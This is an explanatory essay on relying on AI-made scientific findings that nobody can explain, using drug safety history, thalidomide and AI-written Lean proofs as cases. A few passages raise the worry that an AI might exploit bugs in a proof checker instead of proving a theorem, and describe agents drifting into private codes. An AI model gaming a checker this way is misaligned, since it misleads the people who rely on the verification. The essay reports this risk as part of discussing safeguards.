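| Method | Kidney molecule | Aircraft bracket | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Doctors and patients report suspected side effects | Mechanics report cracks | Harms that nobody connects with the product |
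| Registry | Researchers follow users and non-users | Airlines record each part's batch and flights | Rare harms, if the registry is small |
| Inspection | Regular blood tests | Ultrasonic checks at fixed intervals | Damage that the test cannot detect |
| Stopping rule | Stop the tablets if a blood test passes a set limit | Ground the fleet if a bracket cracks early | Problems that nobody wrote a rule for |
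| Withdrawal | Trace patients and give them another treatment | Replace every bracket from the batch | Harm already done |

A stopping rule is best written before anyone has sales to protect. The FDA (2026) label for vepdegestrant, a breast cancer drug approved in May 2026, includes a rule for stopping treatment in individual patients. The drug can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover. Doctors pause treatment if the corrected interval exceeds 480 milliseconds, and end it if a dangerous rhythm develops. They need a heart recording to apply this rule, but they don't need to know why the interval lengthened.

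Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, so the kidney trial should also follow patients for a while after their last tablet.

### Harms that monitoring catches late or never

Some harms take longer to appear than patients have been monitored. In vepdegestrant's main trial, only about 19 of the 312 patients who took the drug (6%) did so for more than a year. Even if none of them suffered a particular late harm, it could still affect up to about one in seven long-term users. That uncertainty may be acceptable for people with advanced cancer, which typically worsened within five months even on the drug, but it would be a serious problem for kidney patients who might take a tablet for 30 years.

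Other harms look like ordinary illness. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 kidney patients have a heart attack each year, and that the molecule raises this to 11. A million users would suffer 1,000 extra heart attacks a year, but a doctor with 20 such patients would see one extra case in 50 years and could not tell which one it was. In a registry of 10,000 users and 10,000 non-users, about 110 users and 100 non-users would have heart attacks in a year, a gap that chance often produces. With 100,000 in each group, the numbers would be about 1,100 and 1,000, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time. Even that gap might exist because the users were sicker to begin with.

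Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a randomised trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among those taking a placebo. The difference appeared mostly after 18 months of use. Millions of people had taken the drug by the time it was withdrawn. Merck knew how rofecoxib relieved pain, so the case shows that drugs whose mechanism is known need monitoring too.

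Monitoring can fail completely when everyone is exposed. If a government changes the benefit schedule for the whole country at once, there is no comparison group left, and a slow rise in debt or illness could have many other causes.

### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law scholar Jonathan Zittrain (2019) uses the title phrase for the drawbacks of accepting answers without working out the theory behind them. The phrase comes from "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make software harder to change later. Drug companies have long taken on intellectual debt by testing substances until one works. Zittrain thinks taking on such debt is often worthwhile, but worries that machine learning makes it possible in almost every field.

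Aspirin is a mild case, because people took it for more than 70 years without knowing how it worked and mostly benefited. A chemist at the German company Bayer made it in a pure form in 1897, and Bayer began selling it two years later. In 1971 the pharmacologist John Vane reported that it stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

The explanation also showed why aspirin can make the stomach bleed, since prostaglandins protect the stomach's lining. But it did not reveal every harm. In the early 1980s, about a decade after Vane's discovery, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome by comparing which medicines sick and healthy children had taken. The syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox.

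Intellectual debt tends to cause harm when somebody changes something, as the navy did when it replaced lemons with limes. It may never cause harm if conditions stay the same, errors show quickly and a replacement is available. BASF's ammonia catalyst was in use for about 60 years before chemists explained how it worked, and the delay did little harm. The comparison with financial debt is partly misleading, because a borrower normally knows how much they owe and when it is due, but nobody knows how much harm an unexplained drug might do or when. The drug may also harm people other than those who benefited from it.

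Zittrain also worries about unexplained tools that affect one another. Twenty drugs can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so no company can test them all. But knowing how the body removes a drug can replace much of this testing. An enzyme called CYP3A helps to break down vepdegestrant, and a drug that strongly blocks the enzyme raised patients' exposure to vepdegestrant 1.7-fold. Doctors therefore avoid combining vepdegestrant with any strong CYP3A blocker, or halve its usual dose if they can't. This precaution doesn't depend on knowing how vepdegestrant fights cancer. A company could likewise learn how the body removes the kidney molecule without knowing how the molecule protects kidneys.

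Software can interact in the same way. Zittrain retells how the biologist Michael Eisen found an ordinary used book on Amazon for $1.7 million in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's program set its price at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.27, so a $100 book would pass $1.7 million after 41 rounds.

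This example is weaker evidence against unexplained tools than it first seems, because each rule can be stated in one sentence and the failure came from combining them. Explaining every tool separately would not prevent such failures, so somebody has to monitor the combined result and set limits on it, such as a maximum price.

### Thalidomide before anyone knew how it worked

Thalidomide is the severe case. According to *Unlocking a dark past* (Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape, 2018), the West German company Grünenthal made the drug while looking for an antibiotic. It didn't work as an antibiotic, but it put about 60% of patients to sleep. Because rats and mice tolerated very high doses, the company declared it completely safe, even for pregnant women with morning sickness. It went on sale in October 1957.

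Companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries (Vargesson, 2015, *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*). Doctors soon reported nerve damage in some patients. These reports worried Frances Kelsey, the FDA physician responsible for the drug's application in the United States. She was also concerned about its effects in pregnancy, and she refused to approve it despite pressure. The reports of nerve damage therefore helped protect Americans from the much worse birth defects that thalidomide caused.

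Elsewhere, babies were born with shortened or missing limbs and damage to their ears, eyes and internal organs. The cause was not identified until 1961, when two doctors, Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia, independently traced the defects to thalidomide. The drug had harmed more than 10,000 children by the time most countries withdrew it. Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*, report that a single 50-milligram tablet was enough to cause birth defects if a woman took it between about 20 and 36 days after conception.

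Months passed between a woman taking the tablet and giving birth, which helps explain the delay. But doctors rarely saw such limb defects, which made the cases easier to notice. Between 2% and 4% of babies in the United States have a major birth defect from any cause. If thalidomide had instead caused 10,000 extra cases of a common heart defect, spread over 46 countries, doctors might have taken much longer to notice.

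Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape think the thalidomide case shows how important it is to understand what a drug does to its target before selling it. Understanding this would have helped, but it would have meant waiting half a century. Testing the drug on pregnant rabbits would have been much quicker. Rabbits and monkeys develop limb defects from thalidomide, while rats do not, even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram.

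### Thalidomide's return

In 1965 a doctor reported that thalidomide relieved a painful inflammation that some leprosy patients develop. In 1999 researchers showed that it also worked against multiple myeloma. The FDA approved it for the leprosy complication in 1998 and for myeloma in 2006, under a strict programme to prevent patients from taking it while pregnant. The programme's designers had to know who was at risk and when, but they still did not know how the drug caused harm.

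Controls like these depend on everyone following them. *Teratogens*, a Brazilian review, cites 34 thalidomide births in South America from the 1960s to the 1990s, all but one in Brazil. Most of the mothers were being treated for leprosy. In a later case, a pregnant woman took tablets prescribed for her mother's myeloma. Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues add that the packet had a picture warning pregnant women not to take the drug, and some people thought it meant the drug was a contraceptive.

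### What the discovery of cereblon made possible

In 2010 a Japanese team that included Ito and Handa attached thalidomide to tiny beads, mixed the beads with material from cells, and looked at which proteins stuck to them. One was cereblon, whose function nobody knew. The team then gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that could not bind the drug. This protected the embryos from deformities when they were exposed to thalidomide, which is strong evidence that the drug causes deformities by binding to cereblon.

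Cereblon is part of a group of proteins that tag other proteins for destruction. In 2014 two teams found that lenalidomide, a stronger relative of thalidomide, makes this group tag two proteins that myeloma cells need. When researchers changed a single amino acid in either protein, the drug no longer destroyed it, and the cancer cells became resistant.

Chemists had developed lenalidomide before anyone knew about cereblon, by modifying thalidomide and testing the results. So they could improve the drug without an explanation, at least up to a point. The explanation helped most when they wanted to go further:

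- **Drugs for resistant cancers.** Nooka (2026), in *CELMoDs in multiple myeloma*, describes newer drugs that bind cereblon and are meant to work when the older ones stop working. Iberdomide is one of them.
- **A new kind of drug.** Vepdegestrant has two active ends. One binds the oestrogen receptor, which drives many breast cancers, and the other binds cereblon, which then helps to tag the receptor for destruction. AACR's *First-in-class Protein Degrader Approved for ESR1-mutated Breast Cancer* describes it as the first drug of its type approved for any cancer.

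In a randomised trial, 41% of patients on an iberdomide combination had no detectable cancer, compared with 21% on a standard combination. The FDA gave iberdomide accelerated approval in August 2026 based on this surrogate measure. McCormick (2026), in *Iberdomide Regimen Cuts RRMM Progression Risk by 51%, Trial Finds*, reports that the median time before the disease worsened or the patient died was later found to be 42 months, compared with 20 on the standard combination. The median follow-up was only 23 months, so the 42-month figure depends on relatively few patients. Severe shortages of one type of white blood cell were also far more common on the iberdomide combination, at 84% compared with 11%.

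Vepdegestrant has a smaller benefit. Among patients whose tumours had a particular mutation, the median time before the cancer progressed was 5.0 months, compared with 2.1 months on an older drug. Chemists can use a good explanation to develop a new kind of drug, but the drug may not be very effective.

Knowing about cereblon has done less to make these drugs safe in pregnancy. In 2018 researchers found that thalidomide and two of its relatives all cause human stem cells to destroy SALL4, a protein involved in limb growth. People born with a faulty SALL4 gene can have limb defects so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken them for victims of the drug. The evidence for this link is still incomplete, because mice with a more human version of cereblon did not develop limb defects. This is possibly because their SALL4 differs too, and Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape called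 for a test in mice with human-like versions of both proteins.

The FDA still restricts the distribution of iberdomide because of the danger to a fetus. Based on studies in rats and the drug's mechanism, it also warns that vepdegestrant can harm a fetus, although no data exist on pregnant women who took it. Thalidomide's danger first became clear from the children it injured.

### Four rules for unexplained findings

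Zittrain proposes a collective balance sheet of intellectual debt, so that people know where they rely on unexplained answers. Heidari and Mohseni offer a version of this for research, in four rules:

1. A paper that reports a finding made by AI states whether any person can explain why it holds.
2. An argument that relies on an unexplained finding says so.
3. Funders pay for the work of explaining such findings, and institutions give researchers credit for it.
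4. That work starts with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, those that many other findings depend on, and those that affect people's ability to direct science.

These rules concern the scientific record. Applying them to products requires somebody to pass the same information to the people who buy, repair or regulate the product. The rules also don't settle whether people may use a finding in the meantime. How much this matters depends on what happens if the finding fails.

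Suppose an AI system finds an ingredient for a skin cream that relieves dry skin, and nobody knows why it works. Most users who get a rash will notice within days and stop using the cream, and the company can recall it. The company should state on the packet that the mechanism is unknown, but it can wait to find out how the ingredient works. A blood test before sale can show whether the ingredient reaches the blood. If it does, the company should not wait, because the cream could harm a fetus or an organ without any sign on the skin. If another company puts the ingredient in a baby lotion, that company should say that it is relying on the same unexplained result.

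If the alloy in an aircraft bracket fails, hundreds of people could die, but airlines can ground aircraft and replace parts. The manufacturer should warn suppliers in the specification that nobody can explain the alloy's strength, and designers who use the alloy in another part should record that they depend on the same finding. Engineers can keep sample brackets under realistic loads in a laboratory, with several more years of wear than the brackets on the oldest aircraft, so that there is still time to act if a sample cracks. But samples can miss a rare flaw like the one that broke the titanium fan hub, so the manufacturer should also pay for research into the mechanism from the start, before thousands of aircraft depend on the alloy.

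Suppose an AI system designs a bacterium that digests plastic waste in the sea. In laboratory tanks it dies once the plastic runs out, but nobody knows why. If it were released and later adapted to feed on fishing nets or the coating of undersea cables, monitoring would reveal the problem but provide no way to stop it. Australia has had a similar problem with cane toads, which it released in 1935 to eat beetles in sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, and scientists have tracked the toads' spread ever since without being able to reverse it.

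More tank tests would not be enough. Even 300 tanks without an escape from the expected pattern would not rule out a failure rate of up to 1% per tank, and the sea would give the bacterium far more time and space to evolve. The fourth rule makes this finding a top priority for explanation, but Heidari and Mohseni generally allow people to use a verified finding before it is explained. In this case, the explanation should come before the release. The most urgent question is why the bacterium dies without plastic, rather than how it digests plastic. Researchers could also try to make it depend on a nutrient that people have to supply. If that proved reliable, monitoring would be useful again, because people could end the release by withholding the nutrient.

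Heidari and Mohseni make an exception for emergencies, letting researchers put off understanding their results if the stakes are exceptional, the affected people or their representatives decide democratically, the decision is public, and explaining the results takes priority afterwards. The exception covers only the research, not the release of what it produces. Even if a government applied the same conditions to a release, a vote in one country would not be enough, because the bacterium could drift to the coasts of others.

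## Using discoveries that arrive faster than people can study them

Researchers could probably find time to explain one plastic-eating bacterium before anyone released it, but they could not do this for thousands of unexplained findings a year. The laboratories, clinics and regulators that test findings would also struggle to keep up.

### Carter's forecast and the comparison with chess

Carter expects AI to overtake human scientists much as it overtook chess players. The world champion Garry Kasparov lost narrowly to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. In 2005 two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers in a tournament, and people called such teams of humans and computers "centaurs". In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in under four hours and beat every rival. After that, Carter writes, a human partner added nothing. Carter thinks that AI for science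 is approaching its centaur phase, and that the phase will be short.

AI systems would then form research communities with their own concepts. Carter cites Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that appeared in January 2026, as an early sign of this. Users registered more than 2.5 million agents, some of which stopped using English, though Carter admits that the result was much closer to slop than to science. In such a world, human scientists would spend their time searching AI output for results they could use, and they would miss many good ones.

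Carter's remedy is a "translation layer", a software term for a component that lets two systems communicate. It would include archives for AI findings and AI systems that explain findings instead of making them. Preprint servers and the protein database UniProt are partial models for the archives. Carter also wants research groups to track how communities of AI scientists develop, so that people can see where AI science diverges from human science.

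*The Industrialization of Research* points out that people trust a chess engine's moves because it wins. A chess game ends within hours in a result that both sides accept, but Narayanan and Kapoor note in *Could AI slow science?* that scientific progress has no clear, objective measure. One citation-based measure doesn't even count AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, as disruptive.

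Some individual findings can be scored by their results, as an engine is in a tournament. Weather forecasters score AIFS this way every day, but testing the kidney molecule would give one result after several years, and no full test of the bacterium would be safe.

### A backlog of 2.2 million crystals

Materials scientists already have far more candidates than they can test. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, report that Google DeepMind's GNoME system found 2.2 million new crystal structures by computer, and that outside researchers had made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000.

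The A-Lab in Berkeley made 40 compounds in 17 days, by its own corrected count. At that rate, one such laboratory would need

2,200,000 ÷ 40 × 17 days = 935,000 days, or about 2,560 years

to make them all. A hundred laboratories would need about 26 years. Even this is optimistic, because critics disputed what the A-Lab had made, and because making a powder is a long way from finding a use for it.

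But nobody needs all the crystals. One A-Lab would take about 60 years to make the 52,000 that GNoME identified as lithium-ion conductors, but a battery company could choose the 400 that looked best and have the lab make them in less than six months. The company would then depend heavily on the method used to pick those 400.

Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that announced in 2026 that it could go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It saved most of the time by reorganising the laboratory, which included building its own mouse facility, getting its procedures approved in advance and keeping vets on standby. But a one-day experiment can show only whether a compound has some quick effect in a mouse, not whether it slows a disease that takes years to develop.

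### Too few tests or too little understanding

Blekhman thinks science is short of tests, approvals and trained people, not ideas. Getting a grant takes 12 to 18 months, recruiting patients takes years, and some experiments have to wait for mice to grow old. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering, speeding up one part of a project can save no more than the time that part took. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, and AI makes them 100 times faster, the project still takes 95.05% as long as before.

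Narayanan and Kapoor think a shortage of attention and understanding limits scientific progress. They report that the number of papers published each year rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by any available measure, stayed constant or slowed. One explanation they favour is that scientists can read only so much, so when too many papers appear, they rely on the ones they already know. If so, producing more findings is like adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. They acknowledge that every measure of progress has flaws, and overproduction is only one of several possible causes of a slowdown.

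The two views apply to different kinds of results. A new theory is worth little until people understand it, but a drug can help patients even if their doctors don't know how it works. The kidney molecule would be in a queue for trials.

However, understanding how a drug works can shorten that queue, because an unexplained drug may need a larger trial, with about 75% more patients in the earlier example. When trial places are scarce, a larger trial for one drug leaves fewer places for testing others.

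A reader of Blekhman's essay pointed out that if AI systems propose candidates faster than laboratories can test them, laboratories will test a shrinking share, and what people find out will depend more on the AI's ranking. The reader suggested including two or three low-ranked candidates in each round of tests. If these worked as often as the top-ranked ones over many rounds, the laboratory would know that the ranking wasn't helping, even if nobody could explain how the AI had produced it.

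### Proofs that nobody has grasped

In mathematics, testing can take little effort even when many findings arrive at once. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Complete Lean proofs covered 42% of the results. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, and nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

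On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, likely more than people had ever written in the language, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Alpöge published no readable paper with it, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

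The proof was certified correct the next day in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Volunteers had confirmed four things:

1. The formal statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same proof file.
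3. The code proves that exact statement. Two independent programs compared them.
4. Each step is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Only the first of these requires anyone to understand any number theory, and then only the statement.

The checkers can have faults too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, including some in Lean's kernel, the small program that every Lean proof has to pass. Some people worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner had not seen one try unless somebody asked it to. Programmers responded by writing more checkers (there are now 36) and by proving mathematically that some of them cannot accept a false proof.

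Mathematicians can use the theorem straight away, because they had already proved many results that hold if the Riemann hypothesis is true. Those results no longer depend on an unproved assumption. For example, one test that shows for certain whether a number is prime relies on a generalised version of the hypothesis, which Alpöge also proved. For a 300-digit number, that test takes up to about 950,000 trial calculations. The practical gain is small, because 50 random trials already leave a chance of error below one in 10³⁰.

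Mathematicians can't yet adapt the Riemann proof to other problems by themselves or tell which parts of it are essential. Heidari and Mohseni compare AI-made proofs with the proof of the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken published in 1977 after using a computer to check more cases than any person could read. Mathematicians came to accept that proof partly because people had designed its strategy. The Riemann proof falls somewhere between the two. Alpöge recalls steering the early work and can name the older argument the proof developed from, but writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

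Something like Carter's translation layer is already forming for this proof. Two days after the announcement, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft explanation with three AI systems. The draft is far from finished. According to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), it reduces the problem to thirteen other statements and proves none of them outright.

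A translation can also differ from the original. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof did not match the written one. Anyone who studied the written proof was therefore studying an argument that the computer had not checked.

### Why a drug has no such checker

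A Lean proof contains everything that determines whether it is correct. The rules of logic don't change, so a program can check every step, and anyone can repeat the check. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the full proof in 28 minutes.

Whether the kidney molecule works depends on patients' kidneys, for which we have no axioms. An AI system could derive the molecule's effect from a mathematical model of the kidney, and a checker could confirm every step, but the conclusion could still be wrong if the model is. Safety is also hard to specify for a checker. Unlike the Riemann hypothesis, which has an agreed statement, "safe for people with kidney disease" covers harms that nobody has thought of yet.

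Researchers therefore have to test the molecule in patients. If OpenAI's 372 results had been kidney drugs that each needed a trial of 2,000 people, the trials would have required 744,000 patients.

### Whether to wait for understanding

Evans and Duede think control of nature is beginning to outpace understanding, and they worry about how this will affect scientists. Curiosity has led people to new questions and methods, and scientists may become less curious if researchers in whole fields can control nature without understanding it. The rush to explain the Riemann proof suggests they will stay curious, but few unexplained results will be as famous.

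Heidari and Mohseni want people to remain able to contest what AI systems find, so they object to releasing results faster than researchers can examine them. OpenAI's October release partly meets that standard. The company supplied Lean proofs for many of the results and promised to fund workshops on understanding them, but it published 722 papers at once.

Their exception for emergencies would suit a new epidemic, if an AI system could find a vaccine months sooner by interpreting its own experiments. People would still decide what the research was for. The exception would work badly if used routinely, though, because a legislature could not vote on hundreds of findings a month, and prioritizing most of them for explanation would make little difference to which were explained first.

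*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* acknowledges that human attempts at understanding might slow AI down, and gives some evidence for this. In experiments, cooperating agents have drifted from natural language towards codes suited to their task, and some language models have begun to reason in internal states instead of words. The paper still argues that physics needs explicit theories that a test could refute. When an opaque model fails, people can retrain it, but they have no stated assumption to question.

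That reply is strong for fundamental physics, where progress has often started from sparse data and a new principle. It is weaker for a drug or a catalyst. For example, the claim that a molecule halves the loss of kidney function is already explicit enough for a trial to refute.

### If machines do the checking as well

Laboratories and regulators may come to rely on AI. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that when several AI agents share the scientific work, the human role can shrink to setting the aim, prompting the system and supervising it. Regulators could similarly use one AI system to summarise each application and another to assess it. Only AI systems would then need to be able to interpret the findings, so discoveries that no person could interpret might reach patients.

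*The Industrialization of Research* argues that this would remove the independence that lets scientists catch mistakes. Suppose two reviewers each miss 5% of faulty findings. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 25 out of every 10,000 faulty findings. If the reviewers are AI systems with identical blind spots, 500 will get through, because the second will catch nothing that the first missed. Developers may then train new models on those findings, which makes the errors harder to find.

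An independent check doesn't always require a person who understands the finding. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, to run their checks on a proof that an Anthropic model had helped write. The shared link to Anthropic matters little, because the verdicts came from separate checking programs that anyone can run again.

AI can also help people challenge a result. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after posting it, Vakil added a note saying that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

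With a drug, the independent evidence comes from patients. If an AI regulator wrongly approved the kidney molecule, patients' kidneys would go on failing and doctors could count the failures, so some independent check would remain. But that check would be worth little if the same AI system also chose what the trial measured, collected the data and decided which deaths to blame on the drug.

### Lost benefits, hidden harm and lost skills

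Some of the benefits that Carter fears losing would only be delayed, since a useful crystal in a database will still be there in ten years. But a patient whose kidneys fail in the meantime would lose the benefit permanently.

Using discoveries sooner creates the opposite risk, because harms become harder to notice as products multiply. Researchers needed data on about 100,000 users in the kidney molecule's registry to detect a small rise in heart attacks. For a hundred new drugs, they would have to follow about ten million users, even if they compared each drug's users with the same group of non-users. Many patients would also be taking several of the drugs at once, making it harder to tell which one had caused a harm.

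Heidari and Mohseni are more concerned that a society which can act on the world without understanding it will lose the ability to recognise and correct its mistakes. *The Industrialization of Research* describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. If an AI system can do in hours what a doctoral student does in three years, a university has a reason to admit fewer students. Decades later, few people would be able to judge the AI system's work.

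There is still little evidence that relying on AI erodes people's skills. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI assistance were worse at understanding and debugging code afterwards, and did not save a significant amount of time. This effect is much smaller than a whole profession losing its skills, but such a loss would be slow to repair, because training new experts takes years and requires teachers who still have the skills.

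Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing doctoral students on work done without AI, such as analysing data live or criticising an unfamiliar study. A drug regulator could test its reviewers in the same way, by occasionally giving them an old application with a known flaw and seeing whether they find it without AI tools.
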